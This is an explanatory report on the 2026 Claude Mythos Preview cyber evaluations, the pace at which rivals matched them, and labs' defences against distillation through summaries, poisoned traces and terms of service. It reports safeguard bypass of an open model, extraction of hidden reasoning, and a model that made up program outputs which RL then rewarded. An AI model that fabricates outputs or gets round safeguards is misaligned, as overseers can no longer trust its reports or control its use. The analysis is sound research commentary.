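The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model before its release. Its main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show how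 the model would do against a well-protected one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit flaws. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, the best models would have reached this level in about November 2026. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reported vulnerabilities at 21 organisations rose sharply in April and May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for finding them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

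### When rivals reached its scores

AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available.

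However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic gave Glasswing participants a stronger one. AISI reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network. Epoch AI also found the released version much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

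OpenAI may have closed the remaining gap within weeks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (14 May 2026) reported that third-party tests suggested a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was as powerful as Mythos Preview. It is unclear which version of Mythos Preview the tests used. OpenAI has since gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved a better-defended network in every completed run.

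GPT-5.5 was almost certainly not a response to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that a new training run takes about three months, and OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 just over three weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks such skills increasingly emerge as models get better at programming and at working on their own. If so, any lab with a strong general model will acquire them whether or not it hears of another lab's success. As with the IMO, two leading labs reached similar results at nearly the same time.

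Models with open weights took longer:

| Results published | Model | Tester | Result | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | AISI | Level with the early version | 23 |
| 14 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Third parties, according to Axios | Level, version unclear | 37 |
| 23 July | Kimi K3 (open weights) | UK AISI and CAISI | Well below the best closed models | 107 |
| 29 September | GLM-5.3 (open weights) | Fasano and colleagues | Close in exploit tests | 175 |

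GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June, was the strongest open model at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, much closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to the early Mythos Preview's 22, so its single completion doesn't show that open models had caught up in three and a half months.

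Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Mythos Preview, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's September tests the model came close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits. Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it supports the company's warning that the ability would spread.

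Other testers were more cautious. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leaders. By September, an open model had come close to Mythos Preview on one kind of test, but these results don't show that it had caught up overall.

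### How much the restriction delayed followers

Anthropic kept models of this class off general sale for only nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview at these tasks, and put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with safeguards against misuse. Z.ai therefore had time to train GLM-5.3 on Fable 5's outputs before announcing it 66 days later. Rivals could also have trained on outputs from GPT-5.5, another strong model, since April. Both models' safeguards would have made it harder to collect examples of hacking, but not of ordinary programming.

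Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining, is the stage at which another model's outputs are most useful. A company can also improve its model quickly at this stage without using another model's outputs, and Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but this is unproven. There are also allegations of distillation from Claude Fable 5.

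Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after Fable 5 went on sale, so it had already finished, or nearly finished, a strong model before Fable 5 was available. Z.ai trained its 320-billion-parameter model further without changing its size. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's gain came largely from size, Z.ai also took a different route.

The time followers took to match earlier models that anyone could buy gives a rough idea of how long they would have taken to match Mythos Preview without the restriction. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models released in 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, so if open models had kept the same distance behind the trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. GLM-5.3 came close on exploit tests in a little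 over four months. Those tests show no sign that restricting Mythos Preview slowed followers. GLM-5.3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level on Epoch AI's broader index, so a delay of a few months remains possible.

Restricting access also kept Mythos Preview away from people who would misuse it and could not have built anything similar, a purpose that does not depend on slowing rivals. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August under a licence that lets anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Anthropic bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Glasswing's participants therefore had about 20 weeks to repair software before anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview.

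## Reasoning summaries: how much they keep from a rival

Anyone can generate as many of R1's reasoning traces as they like, but customers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now get only a summary of each trace along with the answer. The summary is meant to give honest customers some idea of how the model reached its answer without giving rivals good training material. Experiments from 2026 have produced different results on how well this works, largely because they test the student model at different stages of its training.

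### What a student learns from a trace

In distillation from text, the student learns to predict the teacher's output one token at a time. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the standard training objective. For one question, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

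where $q$ is the question, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the teacher's output, $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $p$ is the probability the student gives it. A token that the student was certain of adds nothing to the loss, and one to which it gave a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most at the tokens it would not have written itself. A bare answer contributes a term or two to the sum, and a full trace contributes hundreds or thousands.

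Suppose the question is how many people a cinema can seat if it has 23 rows of 18 seats and 47 seats are broken. In its trace, the teacher writes 18 as 20 − 2, calculates 23 × 20 = 460 and 23 × 2 = 46, subtracts to get 414 seats, and then subtracts the 47 broken ones to get 367. The table uses invented probabilities and counts each step as one token.

| Training text | What the student has to predict | Probability it gives | Loss |
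|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 367 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| Trace | Treat 18 as 20 − 2 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Trace | 460 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Trace | 46 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Trace | 414 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Trace | Subtract the 47 broken seats | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Trace | 367 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The student learns from six predictions in the trace but only one in the answer. About three quarters of the trace's loss comes from the trick of treating 18 as 20 − 2, so the student mostly learns that trick, which it can use in other multiplications. A student trained on the answer isn't shown which step it was missing. It can reduce its loss by memorising that this question goes with 367, which doesn't help if the cinema has 24 rows. It also has to do the whole calculation in the fixed amount of computation that a model spends on each token, whereas a student that writes out its steps can spread the work over many tokens.

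A summary of the same trace might state only that the model worked out the total number of seats and subtracted the broken ones. This gives the plan but omits the trick. A student model that already knows the trick, or can find it by trial and error, loses very little by seeing only the summary.

### From visible traces to summaries

Two projects in early 2025 showed how much a student model could learn from a stronger model's reasoning traces. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, without RL, on about 800,000 of R1's worked solutions, including their false starts and self-corrections. The s1 project, led by researchers at Stanford, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and the resulting model could compete with o1-preview in mathematics.

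Projects like s1 were possible because Google showed Gemini's traces. In May 2025 Google replaced them with summaries, saying that a more structured format would be easier for developers to understand and debug. According to Interconnects, the quick reversal was probably due to fear of distillation. Anthropic began summarising traces by default the same month, with Claude Opus 4, and said this would prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) objects that distillation lets others release near-frontier models without equally robust safeguards. OpenAI had hidden o1's traces from the start, partly for competitive reasons.

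The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading labs founded, reported in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that by February 2026 companies with reasoning models typically hid the full traces. The brief describes traces as a prime target for distillation.

AI agents also write text that customers can see between tool calls, such as running a program or opening a file. This text often explains what the agent is about to do and why, so a rival can learn from it too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, says that for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shorten and paraphrase any such passage between 50 and 500 tokens long.

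Customers lose useful information when a lab shows them a summary instead of the full reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers need to read the reasoning when an agent works on its own. The first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning trace, and seeing it may let someone stop the agent before it destroys anything.

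### Anthropic's test on programming problems

Anthropic trained a student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that uses automated tests to check the model's code changes. The student scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% when it learned from summarised traces instead, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese-language article for the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

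The student therefore solved 43 more of the 500 problems when trained on full traces than when trained on summaries, a difference too large to be explained by luck in the choice of problems. The share of the benefit that summaries removed is $8.6/(80.4-b)$, where $b$ is the student's score before training, but the article does not give that score.

| Student's score before training | Gain from full traces (points) | Gain from summaries (points) | Share of gain lost |
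|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.4 | 71.8 | 11% |
| 40% | 40.4 | 31.8 | 21% |
| 60% | 20.4 | 11.8 | 42% |
| 70% | 10.4 | 1.8 | 83% |

The result could mean that summaries remove a tenth of the benefit or most of it, depending on the student's starting score. Anthropic's August risk report offers a clue to that score. Anthropic tested its defences for the report by fine-tuning base models, which normally have had only pretraining, on transcripts of Claude at work. The commentary gives no scores, but says the defences clearly reduced the students' gains on programming and hacking tests, with mixed results in biology. If Anthropic also used a base model in October, the student probably started with a low score, since a model with no practice using programming tools would solve few of the problems. The share of the benefit lost would then be closer to a tenth.

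However, much of such a student's gain would come from learning to use the tools, which it could pick up from almost any transcript. Anthropic could separate this from the effect of the summaries by training another student on Claude's actions and answers alone. If that student also scored about 70%, the summaries would be adding almost nothing, whereas a score of 40% would mean the summaries still pass on a great deal.

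A rival with a good model of its own would start further down the table. If full traces were still worth 8.6 points more than summaries to such a student, most of the benefit would be gone. Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that produce a real improvement in programming, hacking or biology. In August it described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

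### Traces altered to mislead a student

Some researchers have looked for ways to show customers a trace that is of little use for training. One method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. It changes how the teacher picks each token. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and estimates how much harm each candidate token would do to the stand-in's performance if it trained on it. If $p(x)$ is the teacher's normal probability for token $x$ and $\Delta(x)$ is the estimated harm, the teacher picks $x$ with a probability proportional to

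$$p(x)\,e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero the teacher writes normally, and as $\lambda$ rises it picks harmful tokens more often.

The altered tokens also make the teacher's answers less accurate for honest customers. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tried three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. They think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept. Ma and colleagues add that settings strong enough to harm a student often make the text unnatural or incoherent.

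Ma and colleagues proposed trace rewriting as an alternative. The teacher writes its trace as usual, and a second model rewrites it so that the text stays coherent and the answer correct, but a student learns less from it. The rewriting succeeded if the student's accuracy fell by more than a large margin $\delta$ and the teacher's by no more than a small margin $\epsilon$. To find a good instruction for the rewriting model, they had another model propose candidates and scored each by how far it lowered the accuracy of several stand-in students.

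The rewriting reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed about the same and often improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, which Ma and colleagues attribute to stronger students learning the corrupted patterns better. The method can also plant a watermark in the traces that lets the provider recognise a student trained on them, with almost no false alarms.

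*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a milder form of rewriting. A small model removes the teacher model's self-talk and reorders the intermediate conclusions in a way that still lets a person follow the argument. The paper reports that this consistently disrupts distillation, but Ma and colleagues consider the effect limited.

Rewriting leaves an honest customer with the right answer but an unreliable account of how the model reached it. Someone checking an agent's work might be reading reasoning that the lab had deliberately made worse. A summary is less misleading because the customer knows that it leaves things out. Like summarising, rewriting also adds the cost and delay of running a second model on every request.

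### When the student also has reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues focused on students that learn by fine-tuning alone. A rival trying to build the best possible model would probably follow fine-tuning with RL, as DeepSeek did when it alternated between them to train R1. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a defence should therefore be judged by how well the student performs after RL.

They first measured how much distillation from traces helps a student model that will be trained with RL anyway. The benefit varied greatly between students. On average over three sets of mathematics problems, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 24.3% after RL alone and 30.5% after distillation followed by RL. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters rose from 14.7% to 21.5%, but Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gained only half a percentage point each.

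Distillation's training objective helps explain why it works well with RL. The objective penalises a student heavily for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it can't yet carry out. In the researchers' tests, distilled students were usually less accurate on a single attempt than students trained with RL, but solved more of the problems at least once when given up to 128 attempts. Applying RL after distillation can then make those rare successes common.

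In R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and learned nothing if all of them were wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^{16}$. A student model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of learning from it in a given round. Suppose training on summaries raises its success rate to 2% and training on full traces raises it to 5%. Its chance of learning from the problem then rises to 28% with summaries and 56% with full traces. The student trained on summaries starts at a disadvantage, but it can make up the difference with more RL.

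RL does not always make up for the lack of traces. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to answer mathematics problems by writing a program and making up the program's output. Because these answers were often correct, RL strengthened the habit, and the model scored 79.3%. Distillation from a teacher that wrote no programs removed the habit and raised the score to 84.7%.

Javaheri and colleagues next tested antidistillation sampling on two students. The table shows the students' average scores in per cent, with the teacher's relative loss of accuracy in brackets.

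| Traces used | Qwen 0.5B, before RL | Qwen 0.5B, after RL | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Normal traces | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low poisoning (10%) | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild poisoning (30%) | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High poisoning (86%) | 13.1 | 34.3 | not tested | not tested |

For the Qwen student, low and mild poisoning looked effective before RL but made no difference afterwards. However, normal traces had raised its final average by only 0.3 points, so the defence had hardly any benefit to remove. Minerva, one of the two harder tests, is more informative because normal traces added 2.5 points there after RL. Students trained on traces with low or mild poisoning kept almost all of that gain.

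The defence worked against the Llama student. Normal traces raised its final score by 3.6 points, while poisoned traces left it with a lower score than using no traces. The researchers suggest that poisoning may simply have given the student a worse teacher, but they acknowledge that the method can work in some cases. Their evidence against antidistillation sampling is therefore weaker than the paper's title implies. The method also reduces accuracy for every customer, which is a better reason not to use it.

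### Students taught from summaries

Summaries matter more in practice because all three leading labs use them. Javaheri and colleagues began with an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, whose full traces they could use for comparison. They trained one Llama student on the full traces and another on material prepared from summaries. The student taught from summaries did worse immediately after distillation, but after RL the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder tests. Material prepared without the summaries produced no gain on those tests, so the benefit must have come from the summaries.

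The researchers got similar results with two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They also tested Gemini Flash 3.6, but could not tell how much its summaries withheld because they did not have its full traces. They reported their findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before publication.

They conclude that a student model can still learn from a summary of the reasoning if it contains the main ideas. Leaving out more would hurt honest users, since a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a rival collecting training data. They see more promise in refusing requests in a few dangerous fields and in looking for patterns across many requests. Summaries may still be worthwhile because they reportedly help stop models from revealing memorised passwords and other secrets.

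The student models that underwent RL all had 3 billion parameters or fewer, because the researchers lacked the compute to train larger ones. The problems were all mathematical and fairly easy for the closed models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces had a median length of only 175 tokens at the setting used in the main comparison, so a summary had little to leave out. An agent fixing a bug in a large program may write many thousands of tokens, and a summary of a few paragraphs would omit much more.

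After a second round of distillation and RL on harder questions, both students of the open Qwen teacher improved, but the one trained on full traces pulled slightly ahead. The researchers ran this round to check that their set-up was not capping both students at the same score. The gap suggests that some of the advantage of full traces may appear only as the student gets better and the problems get harder. DeepSeek went through three such cycles in training R1, so a serious rival would probably reach that stage.

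### What the results imply for a rival's delay

Anthropic's result is compatible with that of Javaheri and colleagues. Anthropic appears to have tested its students straight after distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues also found that students trained on summaries did worse at that stage. It is not yet known whether RL would close an 8.6-point gap in programming, as it closed the gap in short mathematics problems.

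OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, provides the nearest evidence. According to O'Shei, OpenAI trained students on programming and defensive security tasks, and those given exact traces still outperformed those given high-level summaries after fine-tuning and a small amount of RL. He gives no scores, so the advantage may have been large or slight. A rival could also use much more RL, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its secrecy works. But the finding makes it less likely that the near-equality in mathematics holds for every kind of task.

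Reasoning traces should save a student model more work in agentic programming than on short mathematics problems. A small model can attempt a short problem thousands of times with little compute, and software can check each answer at once. A programming agent may take hundreds of steps before tests can check its change, so each attempt takes more compute and a weak student rarely succeeds. Traces also seem to matter more on very hard mathematics such as AIME, where DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student did far better with R1's examples than with RL alone.

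Summaries protect a lab only if rivals cannot get the full traces some other way. OpenAI reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes new limits on how customers can reuse its models' reasoning. Before these changes, some rivals may have had access to more than summaries.

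None of these experiments measured how much longer a student takes to reach the same level without traces, so they don't directly show how much summaries add to a rival's lag. In the example of 2% and 5% success rates, the student taught from summaries would at first learn from half as many questions, so the early part of RL might take about twice as long. Doubling the length of R1-Zero's entire RL run would have added less than nine days for a lab with 500 chips. RL runs have grown since then, and programming tasks take longer to attempt, so a delay of weeks is more plausible for a rival in 2026. These results give little reason to expect a delay of many months for a lab that already runs RL at scale. A developer that can only fine-tune can't use RL to recover what the summaries omit, so Anthropic's 8.6-point gap better indicates what it loses.

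## Terms of service that forbid training on outputs

A reasoning summary leaves out part of what the model wrote, but the customer still gets the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI therefore make customers agree not to train competing models on those answers. A lab can easily close the account of a customer who breaks this agreement. Winning compensation would be much harder, especially from a foreign company that opened accounts under false names.

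### What each lab forbids

These clauses date from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's terms of that date (OpenAI, 2023) forbade customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), dated the same day, were stricter and forbade using the services to develop any machine learning model.

OpenAI now has separate terms for individuals and businesses. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals, keep the 2023 rule and also forbid extracting outputs automatically. The May 2025 version of its business agreement makes two exceptions. A business may train models that mainly classify or organise data, if it doesn't sell or distribute them, and it may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service.

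Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or service, which includes training competing models, or to help anyone else do so. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives examples of permitted uses, such as tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation and search.

Google has narrowed its rule for developers since 2023. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbade only building competing models and trying to extract the underlying model, such as its weights. A later version also forbade replicating "any component of the Services", including the underlying data. *Gemini API Terms of Service* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, shows the ban on competing models still in force in May 2026.

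xAI's models now come from SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, contain the broadest ban of the four, because it applies whether or not the new model competes with Grok. SpaceXSI also treats performance information about its services as confidential, so a business customer who publishes a benchmark result may be breaking the agreement.

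| Company | What business customers may not do | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop competing AI models with outputs | Private classifiers; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic | Use Claude to build competing products or train competing models | Models that do not compete |
| Google | Develop competing models or replicate any component of the service | Models that do not compete |
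| SpaceXSI | Train any AI system on outputs | Whatever the customer's order form permits |

What counts as competing is often unclear. Anthropic's help page allows summarisation tools but not models for open-ended text generation, although a summariser also generates text. The page allows sentiment classifiers but prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which is how most developers would train one. A university group that trains a small chatbot on Claude's answers for an experiment has no product to sell, but the page still forbids it because the chatbot is general-purpose. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of these four companies and DeepSeek with academic researchers in mind, and found that the terms varied substantially in strictness.

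### Customers the labs refuse

All four companies refuse some customers outright. OpenAI and Google serve only the countries and regions on their lists. OpenAI also excludes anyone on certain US government lists, including the Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to listed companies. The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, to the Entity List in January 2025, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. SpaceXSI refuses people and companies that are under US sanctions or based in countries under a comprehensive embargo. China is not under such an embargo, so this clause does not exclude Chinese companies unless they are under sanctions themselves.

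Anthropic has the strictest rule on ownership. It already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Under *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025, Anthropic now refuses any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

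Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It added that such companies could use distillation to advance their own models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls the ban the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership, and puts the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of that revenue presumably came from customers who had no plans to train a model.

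The rule works best against a company that buys under its own name. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used proxy services and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude. A company willing to use such methods can hide its owners as easily as its location.

### What a lab could win in court

A lab's most direct claim would be for breach of contract. The lab would have to show that the customer accepted the terms, trained a competing model on the outputs and caused a loss. But a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that users own their outputs and may publish them, and that OpenAI's restriction does not bind whoever downloads them. DeepSeek says that the web pages it used to train V3-Base contained many answers from OpenAI's models.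 If DeepSeek got OpenAI's outputs only this way, it broke no promise to OpenAI, because anyone can collect public web pages without an OpenAI account.

Copyright would be more useful to a lab than terms of service because it binds strangers as well as customers. But American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about an AI-generated picture. Text that a model writes with little human creative input probably has no copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI also assign whatever rights they have in the outputs to the customer, and Google says it won't claim ownership. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer obeys its terms, so it could argue that a customer who distils Claude never received them, but this would help only if Anthropic had rights to assign.

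The lack of copyright may also weaken the contract. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create similar protection, a doctrine called pre-emption. Courts have disagreed about how far it reaches. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago let a company enforce a licence that forbade commercial reuse of its telephone listings, although nobody could copyright the listings. The company's claim resembles a lab's claim over outputs. But in 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the data-scraping company Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control copying of posts it did not own.

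In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Mark Lemley of Stanford and Peter Henderson of Princeton doubted that AI companies could enforce their terms, and concluded that clauses against competition would probably be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use. They also noted that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction, although people regularly broke the terms. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies more than a year later, it had not announced any lawsuits against them, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

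A lab that proved a breach would also have to prove how much it had lost. A court would normally set damages to put the lab in the position it would have been in if the customer had kept the promise. The lab would need to separate the sales it lost because the rival trained on its outputs from those it would have lost anyway to a rival with its own engineers, data and RL. Researchers have struggled to measure what outputs contribute even in controlled experiments with student models, and the lab would not have a version of the rival's model trained without the outputs for comparison.

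The contracts themselves limit what a lab can recover from a business customer:

| Company | Can it claim lost profits for distillation? | Limit on total damages | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Yes | Same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Arbitration, though courts can order a customer to stop |
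| SpaceXSI | Only for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct | None if the customer broke the acceptable use policy | Courts in Wichita County, Texas |

SpaceXSI's liability limit does not protect a customer who distils Grok, because SpaceXSI's policy forbids distillation. Anthropic's terms seem the least favourable to the lab. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $200,000 in a year, trains a competing model on Claude's answers and costs Anthropic $20 million in profit. On a plain reading of the terms, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000. It might avoid the limit by proving fraud. California's supreme court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though it can for a simple breach. A customer who lied to open hundreds of accounts would therefore be more likely to owe damages above the limit than one who bought the outputs openly.

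Suing a company in China adds further obstacles. The lab would have to show that the person who opened an account was acting for the company, which is difficult if a reseller supplied the access. It would then have to collect the money. China has signed the main treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, but it has no treaty with the United States on enforcing court judgments. Arbitration therefore gives the lab a better chance of collecting, if it can prove the Chinese company agreed to arbitrate.

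A lab can act much faster by cutting off the customer than by suing. Anthropic can suspend access when it reasonably believes a customer has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It doesn't have to prove its case to a judge or quantify the damage. The terms are most useful as grounds for closing an account, and as a warning to companies with lawyers and American assets. They probably deter a San Francisco start-up, whose investors will ask where its training data came from, much more than a developer in Beijing.

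### Proposals for penalties

In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to develop "new statutory tools to criminalize intentional distillation that violates terms of service". Under such a law, labs would not have to prove financial loss. But if the law relied on the companies' own wording, the companies would decide what was a crime, and researchers could face prosecution over terms as vague as Anthropic's ban on training targets. Lemley and Henderson would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to restrict, because private terms can also discourage legitimate research and competition.

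A 2026 Just Security article argues that legislation on that scale would probably take time and that the government should use its existing powers. Prosecutors might bring charges for stealing trade secrets, but no court has settled whether outputs sold to customers can be secret. The article suggests that the federal law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, since the distillers allegedly used false credentials. Under either law, American prosecutors would find it hard to bring defendants from China to trial.

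The article recommends starting with the Entity List. If that failed, the government could bar American cloud companies from renting the labs computing power for training, and finally cut the labs off from the American financial system. The Commerce Department could add a company to the list on "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. However, Chinese companies on the list have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue the restricted business. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face both financial sanctions and the Entity List, according to *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026). The government could impose either without a new law on distillation.

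Sanctions would also hurt a follower in ways unrelated to its use of outputs, because losing access to American chips or cloud services would leave it with less compute for all its training. A delay in its next model therefore would not show how much distillation had been helping.

### The labs' case and their own training data

Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban. The first is safety, because models trained on Claude's outputs do not inherit its safety measures and Anthropic cannot monitor how people use them. The second is commercial, because customers who train rival models this way benefit from Anthropic's investment while competing with it. Just Security applies the commercial argument to AI labs in general. Labs spend billions on training and recover the money from subscriptions and API fees, so they have less reason to invest if rivals can copy the results and give them away.

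The commercial reason explains the ban much better than the safety one. Anthropic forbids competitors from training on Claude's outputs even if they test their models carefully and watch for misuse. A ban written for safety would depend on what the new model could do and how its developer controlled it. OpenAI's exception for private classifiers fits both reasons, since these models don't compete with ChatGPT and are unlikely to be dangerous.

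Critics object that the labs trained their own models on other people's work without asking. After Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". SpaceXSI, owned by Musk's SpaceX, nevertheless bans training on outputs more broadly than Anthropic does. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a suit by authors who accused it of downloading the books from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

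That ruling helped AI companies defend their use of copyrighted books, but it also makes it harder for them to object to distillation on principle. If a lab may train on a novel without its author's permission, it is not obvious why a rival should need the lab's permission to train on text that has no copyright. The lab has to rely on the customer's promise not to do so. Reddit also relied on a contract when it sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its site in breach of the user agreement.

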